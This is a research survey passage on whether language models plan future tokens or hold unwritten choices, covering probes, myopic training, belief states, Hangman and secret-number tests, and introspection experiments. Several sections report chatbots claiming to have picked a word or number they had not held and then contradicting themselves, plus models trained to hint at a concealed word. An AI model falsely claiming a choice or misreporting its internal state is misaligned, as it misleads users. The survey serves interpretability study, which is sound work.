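A probe can learn to infer things that the model has not computed, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead models plan without training one. They wanted to know how much a model's activations on the prompt are related to its later decisions. The raw vectors are too large for a reliable estimate of mutual information, so they trained a network to compress each group of activations into one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together:

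$$I = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{r_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is how often code $i$ occurs for the prompt, $q_j$ is how often code $j$ occurs for a later decision, and $r_{ij}$ is how often the two occur together. The prompt's code covers all its activations below the last layer, and the decision's code covers the last-layer vector from which the model chooses a later token. If each code has two equally likely values, the mutual information is 1 bit when the codes always match, because knowing one tells you the other, and 0 when they are independent. The researchers divided each result by the highest in the same experiment, which allows comparisons between distances within a task but not of absolute amounts between tasks.

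Researchers trained small models from scratch on tasks that require different amounts of foresight. In the first task, models continued sentences from an artificial grammar with mostly local rules. Ten tokens ahead, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its starting value. The same rapid drop occurred in a larger model with 300 million parameters.

In the second task, the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2 through a network of numbered points. The prompt listed the connections in random order. Here the mutual information did not steadily decline. On short routes, the activations on the prompt shared more information with the second point after the start than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, since the last connection is often the easiest to identify.

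However, this result is consistent with both planning and deferral, because a model that fetched each connection only when it was due would also make later decisions that depend on the prompt. The researchers use mutual information only to compare how this dependence changes with distance, not as a direct measure of planning.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that the model did some of the work in advance. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with them. For cases where the model wrote one correct route, the researchers compared how much information its activations on the prompt held about the other correct route and about the decoy. If the model had only stored the list of connections, the two amounts should have been similar. On short routes, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy.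 On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a complete correct route 60% of the time.

The model had therefore probably done some of the search before it wrote its answer, and it had not ruled out the route it didn't use. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on longer routes to 85% and the ratio to 1.82, but on short routes both figures were slightly lower than with ordinary training. These models learned only to solve this kind of puzzle, so a general language model may not do the same.

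### Coding agents and the code they will write

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested whether an agent's activations reveal how its program will turn out. They recorded 22,714 attempts at 1,231 software tasks by two open models, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and Laguna XS.2. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it had broken something that used to work.

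The researchers trained linear probes to predict each result, and scored them by the probability that a probe ranks a random successful case above a random unsuccessful one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The best score for predicting whether the current program passed all its tests was 0.83. When they shuffled the labels, the scores fell to 0.5, so the probes were not just memorising noise. Probes trained on one set of tasks scored only slightly lower on the other.

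The researchers then had the probes predict the program's state up to 50 steps later. The table shows the probes' approximate scores on Laguna XS.2 for predicting whether the program would pass all its tests.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues call about the first 25 steps the agent's "latent programming horizon". They did not steer or patch the model, so they do not claim that the agent uses this information.

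The horizon may be too long, even as a measure of what the activations contain. A program's label can change only when the agent edits the program, and the median attempt had 52 steps but only two edits. The program was therefore often unchanged 25 steps later, so a probe could predict its future state by recognising its current one, without any information about upcoming edits.

Task difficulty could explain much of the rest. An agent is likely to fail at a hard task whether it is on step 10 or step 60, so a probe that detects difficulty can make a weak prediction at any distance. This would fit with the scores levelling off above chance instead of continuing to fall. The researchers tested the probes on tasks they had not trained on, so a probe could not have memorised which of those tasks were hard, but it could still have detected their difficulty. Comparing the probes with a predictor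 that reads only the task description and the agent's work so far would show how much the activations add. It would also help to count only cases where the agent edits the code between the prediction and the outcome.

### Decoding activations into plain language

The probes for stories and code can only detect properties that researchers have chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "rabbit" at the line break in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which can describe an activation in any words. In principle, its descriptions could reveal the subject of the next paragraph or the end of a story.

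It is hard to tell whether the information in a description comes from the activation or from the model that wrote the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both halves of the autoencoder are first trained on activations paired with summaries of the text before them. The half that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, so it is good at predicting how a text will continue. If it can infer from an activation that the text is a couplet about a carrot and someone who "had to grab it", it could produce "rabbit" even if the activation does not encode that word. The steering experiments on this couplet are evidence that the activation matters there, but most descriptions have not been tested this way.

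*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related objection called text inversion, which is that a decoder may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and describe only that. One way to check is to decode something the text never states. The study applied autoencoders made for four models to 12 versions of those models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Reconstructing the text could not by itself produce a word that was absent from it, although the decoder might have guessed the word from the hints.

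*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check for such guesses. One of its tests measures whether the descriptions reveal a writer's native language, using English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer from the essay itself and, separately, from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that essay. They phrased the question 32 ways so that a single badly worded prompt would not make the text look uninformative. The equivalent test for upcoming content would have a model predict the next paragraph from the text so far, and then from descriptions of the activations at the paragraph break.

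## Training a model not to prepare for later tokens

Probes and patches test a model after training, but we can also ask whether training would lead a model to form a plan in the first place. Training scores a model on each next token separately, so it isn't obvious why the model would use computation at one position to prepare for words that come much later.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether language models prepare for later tokens. They removed the part of training that rewards this preparation and measured how much worse the models became.

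### How a later token trains an earlier position

In training, a model predicts every token of a text. Each prediction has a loss, which is higher when the model gave the right token a lower probability. The gradient measures how the total loss would change if each model weight increased slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but we can separate their effects by position. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss is

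$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum contains the effect of each position on its own prediction. The second contains its effect on later predictions, which exists because attention at later positions reads what the model computed earlier. With two tokens, there are only three terms:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell = \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$$

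Suppose these terms are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5 for one weight. They add up to −0.4, so training increases the weight. This makes the first prediction slightly worse but improves the second one more. Myopic training leaves out the last term, and the remaining two add up to 0.1, so it decreases the weight.

A myopic model can still learn which earlier information to look back at. Wu and colleagues treat the weights that produce keys and values for a later position as part of that position's computation, so the loss at that position still trains them. But training does not reward the model for computing anything at an earlier position solely for later use.

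Activations at one position could help with later predictions for two reasons. One is pre-caching, where the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. For example, working out possible rhymes at the end of the first line of a couplet would be pre-caching, because it does little to predict the line break that comes next. The other is breadcrumbs, where the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help later. Recognising that a text is about physics would leave breadcrumbs, because it helps to predict both the next word and words much further on.

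Myopic training prevents pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

### Tasks that reward preparation

The researchers first designed a task in which preparation should help. At each position, a small two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a signal $z_n$. When the signal was 0, the model had to repeat the number. When it was 1, which happened with probability $p$, the model had to give

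$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A model can calculate $\sin(10\,x_n)$ when it reads each number, so that it only has to add up ten stored values when it needs the sum. If it waits, it has to calculate ten sines at once. The table shows the loss divided by $p$ for each kind of training. A model that always answered 0 would score 1.26.

| Probability of needing a sum | 1% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
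|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Loss with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary model stored the sine of each number after its first layer, even when $p$ was 0.01. At that value, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a particular sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Storing a value the model will probably never use can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources and helps a lot when the value is needed.

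More training would probably not have closed the gap. One of the researchers reported that the myopic model's loss stayed at its starting level throughout the run (the reply is quoted in *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong).

The researchers found a similar result when they trained models with GPT-2's design on 10 million multiplication problems. The ordinary and myopic models were both nearly perfect when each number had up to three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model.

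They also padded each number from five digits to ten with meaningless zeros. This helped the ordinary model, probably because it used the extra positions for intermediate calculations. Training did not reward the myopic model for doing that, and its accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

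### Ordinary text needs much less preparation

On ordinary text, the gap was small. The researchers trained models with GPT-2's smallest design, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic model 3.40. A third model, which could not read earlier positions at all, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore gained most of the benefit of looking back:

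$$\frac{5.33 - 3.40}{5.33 - 3.28} = \frac{1.93}{2.05} \approx 0.94$$

About 94% of the benefit came without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. The myopic model did better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but soon fell behind as the earlier text it could draw on grew.

Another test measured how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's current predictions. The researchers trained a model that read the activations for earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model, so it only had to make the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation seems to have worsened the ordinary model's predictions very little.

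To see whether the gap depends on size, Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, though they give these results only as graphs. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The models had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation they had learned, which would make the gap look too small. Switching to a new kind of training may also have disrupted the larger models more, which would make the gap look too large.

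These results are weak evidence about long responses from frontier models, because all these models are small and several years old, and passages of 64 tokens are too short for a model to plan the next paragraph. Ma and Rui studied newer and larger models and found that rhymes become easier to decode at the line break as models grow, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information.

### Giving the two jobs separate positions

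If storing information for later competes with predicting the next token, separating the two jobs should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, using models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted an extra token after every ordinary one and had the model make its prediction there. The model kept the keys and values of the ordinary tokens for later use and discarded those of the extra tokens after a short window.

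This reduced the loss at every size, by 0.042 nats in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. However, the extra token also gives the model more computation before each prediction. In a control model that had this extra computation but did both jobs at the extra token, the loss fell by 0.021 nats at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs therefore accounts for about 0.02 nats at either size. The larger reduction in the largest model comes from the extra computation, so it isn't evidence that the two jobs compete more as models grow.

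The experiment supports the idea that preparing for later tokens has a drawback, but gives no sign that this drawback grows with model size. It also doesn't show what the models store, which could be a plan or just a better record of the text for attention to read later.

### Looking back needs preparation too

A model could have a large myopia gap without planning its words, because looking back at the text when needed can also depend on preparation. An induction head, for example, works only if the model has already recorded at each token which token came before it.

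In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested models on a task that depends on such records. The first half of each text consisted of random tokens, and the second half of tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. To predict the second half, a model had to mark which tokens in the first half came after an "A". These marks did not help it predict the random tokens, so myopic training did not reinforce them, and myopic models failed to learn the task. In ordinary language, the previous word usually helps to predict the next one, so a myopic model may record it anyway.

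Rofin and colleagues describe a third reason why a model might compute something before it is useful, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns for one position may also run at others. For instance, a model that learned to work out rhymes for the ends of lines might also do so where they aren't useful.

They measured the three influences in a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Such models learn to represent the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the 95% confidence intervals for the influences were 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing, 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, and −4.7 to 2.7 for the direct effect on the next prediction. The model seems to have learned most of this information because it was useful at other points in the game.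 A language model could come to represent information about later tokens in the same way, without preparing for those particular tokens.

### The argument that looking back discourages a summary

A model could prepare for everything that might follow by keeping a belief state, which is a summary $b_t$ of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the full text does:

$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

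A recurrent network has to compress the preceding text into a summary because it keeps only a fixed-size state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that training a transformer to predict the next token doesn't encourage a compact summary at each position, because the model can predict well by looking up earlier tokens when needed.

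Their example uses taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Two routes may reach the same junction by different streets. If they also have the same destination, the rest of the journey does not depend on how the taxi got there, so a model with a good summary should continue both routes identically. An ordinary transformer always chose a legal turn when tested on single steps, but gave identical continuations for only 65% of such pairs of routes. When the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with random detours, it completed a valid route 85% of the time.

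They then added a second training goal, called next-latent prediction. A small extra network had to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. This network could not look back at the text, so the transformer had to put whatever the network needed into the current vector. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both goals perfectly, each of these vectors is a belief state.

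With this training, the share of identical continuations rose to 71%, and the share of valid routes with detours rose to 95%. The vectors also became more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 instead of 160. Training a transformer to predict several future tokens at once gave almost the same compactness and the same score on detours, so a model doesn't need to predict its own vectors to get most of these benefits.

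The method had less effect on ordinary language. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the models predicted the next token slightly less well. A compact summary may help more when the true state is small, such as a position on a map with 4,580 junctions.

### Evidence that transformers keep one anyway

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue that next-token training can nevertheless lead a transformer to represent the whole future. To illustrate why, they use a source that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but this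 is because the reader can't tell which of the two digits was random. If it was the 0, another 0 must follow, and if it was the 1, a 1 must follow.

The two cases have the same next-token prediction but differ in what can follow that token. If the next digit is 1, "011" must continue with 0, while "101" continues with a random digit. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference.

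The researchers trained small transformers on similar sources and looked for belief states in the residual stream. One source generated two random digits, then a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. A reader of this source can have 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token predictions. The distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$).

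This whole structure appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from every layer. The final layer can lose information that isn't needed for the next token, but attention can still use what earlier layers stored.

This is one reason the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Teoh and colleagues show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee a compact summary in the final layer, while Shai and colleagues find that some models have a summary spread over several layers. According to the theory behind the second study, a recurrent network needs such a summary to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis for transformers, because a transformer could look back at "01" or "10" when the difference begins to matter. Their probes also show only that the summary can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

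Their sources had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested the idea on more realistic text, whose style depended on a hidden variable with eight possible values. A linear map could recover a noisy version of the correct beliefs from the model's residual stream. But a control model could also estimate the variable's current value fairly well after enough text, so recognising the current style explains part of this result.

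A complete belief state for natural language would often be too large for one vector. If a prompt contains a long document and the user might ask about any part of it, the belief state must preserve nearly all of it. For this reason, Shai and colleagues expect language models to compress their belief states. A belief state also differs from a stored plan, because it could encode that a poem needs a word rhyming with "grab it" without settling on "rabbit".

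### What teacher forcing rewards

Language models usually train with teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where they would have written different ones. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how this can prevent a model from learning to plan.

In their task, several separate paths start at the same point, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. Suppose the paths are 5–12–40–7 and 5–31–8–22, and the goal is 22. To choose 31 as the first step, the model has to work backwards from 22 to 8 to 31. The later steps are easy during training, because the model is given the correct 31 and only has to find the connection from 31 to 8 in the prompt.

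The model quickly learns this lookup and then makes almost no errors on the later steps. Ordinary training includes gradients from those steps that could reward preparation at earlier positions, but with so few errors, they provide little useful signal. Only the first step still requires a plan, and its loss alone gives the model too little guidance to discover the whole backward search.

Both transformers and recurrent Mamba models failed in this way, even though they fitted all 200,000 training examples. On new examples, they chose the correct path about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time when there are five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

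The task was not too hard for the models. They learned it easily when the researchers trained them to write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup. Hiding the correct answer from the input and making the model predict every step at once also helped on some of the smaller problems. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained without a fixed order of prediction solve the task reliably. Models trained with next-latent prediction also solved nearly all the problems Teoh and colleagues tested, including those with seven paths.

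Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories present a similar problem. An author may need to choose a character's background before writing the conflict that the background will later resolve. During training, a model is given both the background and the conflict when it predicts the resolution, so it may learn to produce a plausible ending without learning to set one up. They have not tested this. Teacher forcing also doesn't always prevent planning. In the route-finding task of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction did some of the search in advance.

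### Whether later training increases planning

After this first stage, developers usually train models to follow instructions and to produce responses that people prefer. Some of these methods, including reinforcement learning, score a whole response that the model wrote itself. A bad first step can then lower the score, because the model continues from that step instead of the correct one. This kind of training could therefore encourage planning more than the first stage does.

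*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback become worse at predicting ordinary text, but their own writing becomes more predictable. These models consistently produce certain stretches of wording, called anchor spans, which could serve as a blueprint for a long response. But wording can also be predictable because the model strongly favors certain tokens at each step, without a stored plan. And once the model has written an anchor span, it can look back at it when writing later tokens, so the blueprint could be in the text rather than in the model's activations.

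Nainani and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B on Python tasks that the version trained to follow instructions had solved. The base model solved all 11 tasks that the instruction-trained model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that model had solved by planning. This fits the idea that instruction training improves planning, although the 13 tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

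The base model often had planning features too, so instruction training did not create the ability from nothing. The researchers think the training mainly helps the model choose the right plan. In one task, suppressing the instruction-trained model's feature for sorting made it produce the same failed solution as the base model.

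## Holding a choice that was never written down

A language model that prepares little in advance can usually look back at the text instead. This doesn't work if a user asks it to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret, because the conversation doesn't contain the number. If the model replies that it has picked a number but hasn't written it anywhere, its later answers can depend on that number only if its activations hold it.

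### What the cache can hold

Chance enters a language model only when the software picks the next token. If 3 and 7 are equally likely and the software picks 7, the model writes "7" and every later token can attend to it. The software never makes that pick if the model doesn't write the number. The key-value cache comes from a fixed calculation on the text. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, conclude that an unwritten decision leaves no trace in the hardware.

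That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed calculation can still produce a number. While processing its own reply ("OK, I've picked one"), the model could work out "7" from the text so far and store it there, much as some models store a rhyme at a line break. Later tokens could then read it from the cache. The same text would always lead to the same number, but the model words its reply differently each time, so the number could also vary and would look to the user like a free choice. Without a stored copy, the model could recover the number only by repeating the whole calculation, since many numbers fit the visible text equally well.

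Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot reliably answer consistently with a secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" are both still possible in a game of Hangman, and the player guesses Z. The right answer is no for "planet" and yes for "puzzle". The model has the same text to work from in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each, and it can't reliably be right in both.

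The proof assumes that the secret word is independent of the text. It shows that a model can't play correctly for every possible word after the same conversation. But a model that always settles on "planet" after that conversation could still play correctly. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

### Asking for the secret number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The user asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, a reply written by the researchers said that it had done so, and the user then asked whether it was a particular number. The researchers ran 200 separate conversations for each number. If a model picks a number before it hears the question and answers honestly, then

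$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1$$

For example, if a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest, it should answer yes 60% of the time when asked about 7, 40% of the time when asked about 3, and never when asked about any other number.

Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a sum below 0.05, so they denied almost every number. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

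A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model held a number. GPT-4o's sum should have stayed at 1 when the researchers changed the range, but it was 2.18 for a range of three numbers and 0.08 for a range of twenty.

The individual answers are more informative because, for a given range, the text before the question was identical in every conversation, and so was the cache. A model with a stored number should therefore have answered yes to that number and no to the others, apart from some randomness in choosing its answer. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. With much less randomness, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5%. That is closer to what a stored 7 would produce, but it would also happen if the model stored nothing and computed only when asked that 7 was the most plausible secret number.

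Some models write private reasoning before they reply, but the researchers supplied the reply in this test. The models could therefore reason only after they received the question, and no hidden reasoning carried over from before it. The scripted reply doesn't make the test unfair for a model without hidden reasoning, because its activations on a given text are the same whoever wrote it.

Huang and colleagues also had two models choose one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

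The missing stored object, which the researchers blame, explains only part of the failure. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they told it the object at every step, and in 72.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from the difficulty of making many comparisons reliably, even with the object in view.

Their last test was a magician's trick in which the model had to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to repeat, move and remove them. If the model does this correctly, the last remaining number equals one that it set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the best, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reached 26%. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145. These reasoning models didn't need to have held any numbers, because they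 could invent four at the end, write out every step, and look back at what they had written.

### Hangman with and without hidden reasoning

If a model picks a word in its hidden reasoning, it can look back at that reasoning later, provided the software keeps it. If the software deletes the reasoning after each turn, it also has to process the rest of the conversation again without it. This erases any information from the reasoning that was stored in the vectors for the model's reply.

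To measure the difference, Baldelli and colleagues had a model host Hangman for four turns, then continued the game in several separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the game so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed and had not already given the word away during the game.

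The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games. In the last column, the researchers discarded the reasoning but had the model update a short page of private notes after each turn.

| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

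The models could play when they had a written record of the word, but rarely could without one. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, and keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

A written record helped less when the model played a patient with a secret illness. Keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3 235B's score from 14% to 82%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 16%. Qwen3 32B often gave the illness away.

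The models often revealed the same words. The larger GPT-OSS model favoured "planet" and the smaller one favoured "python". A model that reliably arrived at "planet" from the visible text could pass the test without any record of its choice, but the scores in the first column suggest that this rarely happened. The scores don't show what the activations held before the software deleted the reasoning.

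The researchers saw the same problem in a short demonstration with commercial chatbots in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's hidden reasoning gave its word as "GALAXY". When the player guessed A, Gemini answered that there was no A, and the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE". ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have a word. When the researchers pressed them, all three chatbots said they had none.

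### A voice assistant in late 2026

In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice. The assistant had to choose a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, say how many digits were in the right place and how many belonged elsewhere. Only 27,216 numbers are possible, so the researchers could check which ones still fit after every answer.

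In every game, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number, then contradicted itself after four to seven guesses. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it answered that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, the number it named at the end contradicted most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten the number.

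The five games were all played in Turkish, on one account and one day, and a voice product may be weaker than the best text models. OpenAI does not document whether the voice product keeps hidden reasoning between turns. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI's developer interface can now keep it, and newer Claude models do so by default. A newer model could do better at these games because it has a written record, even if its activations hold no more than before.

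A newer model could also play better through stronger reasoning alone. The researchers simulated a host with no fixed number. Before each answer, it picked a random number that fit all its earlier answers, replied as if it were the secret, and then forgot it. This host never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host. Good play is therefore only weak evidence that a model has stored a choice.

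Continuing the game in separate copies is a better test, because a host like this would often settle on different numbers in different copies. But a model could still pass by working out the same favourite number each time. To tell a stored choice from a recalculated one, researchers have to change the model's activations.

### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models, mainly Opus 4.1. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey used a technique called prefilling to replace its answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model said that it was an accident.

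Lindsey then repeated the conversation, this time adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model now tended to say that it had meant to use the word, and it made up a reason for using it.

Lindsey built this steering vector from the model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about bread".

A model asked whether it meant a word could work out from the text what it would have said, or it could look back at what it had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey found that adding the vector after the prefilled word, where the model is asked whether it meant it, did not have a similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its activations from before the word, as if they contained a record of what it had intended to say.

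Lindsey measured the effect on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often when Lindsey injected the vector into layers slightly past the middle of the network. Comparison with vectors for unrelated words showed that the effect depended on the match between the vector and the prefilled word. The reduction was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

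However, the vector may have changed how the model understood the sentence rather than what it intended to say. If the sentence's activations now suggested bread, a model that worked out its likely answer afresh from them would also find "bread" reasonable. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, but it could do so correctly and still associate the sentence with bread. A sharper test would add the vector only at the token just before the answer, where the model forms its prediction.

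The experiment also used a single style of prompt and an artificial intention supplied by the researcher. The word was due immediately, so the model had to predict something at that point anyway. A model asked to pick a secret number may not have to state it for many turns, and it can write "I've picked one" without choosing a number.

In an experiment separate from the one with prefilled words, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a thought might have been added to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best settings, the model detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. This is a reason to distrust models' explanations of what they were thinking.

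In another of Lindsey's experiments, which comes closer to keeping a secret, the model had to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Its activations represented the word as it wrote, and did so more strongly than when it was told not to think about the word. In Opus 4.1, this signal had faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on the writing. A model can therefore represent a word it isn't writing, but the prompt in this experiment contained the word, so attention could fetch it again at every token.

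### When the model writes its plan down

A reasoning model often states its choices in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. For example, it may write "Let's convert this to decimal first". It can then look back at that sentence in later steps.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in these traces matter most. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and ten mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

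To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they used only the attempts in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning there. They then compared how often each final answer $a$ occurred:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

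If two answers are equally common without the sentence, but one rises to 90% with it, the importance is about 0.51. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is 0.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more on this measure than calculations or recalled facts. With a simpler method, in which the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. But once the model has written a plan, the calculation may be almost certain to follow, in which case the decision that led to the answer came earlier.

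The model's attention showed a similar pattern. Certain attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which were mostly the same from head to head. These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did.

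High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that later steps depend on it, so the researchers also hid one sentence at a time from all later tokens, in every layer and head. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results agreed only loosely with those from rewriting the trace, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because hiding a sentence mainly measures its direct effect, while replacing it also changes everything the model writes in between.

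Hiding a sentence removes access to both its words and anything else the model computed at those tokens. The experiment therefore shows that later steps use the written plan, but not whether they need only its wording or also a fuller plan stored in the activations at those tokens. Researchers could test this by keeping the words and replacing only the activations with those from a trace where the same sentence led to a different approach.
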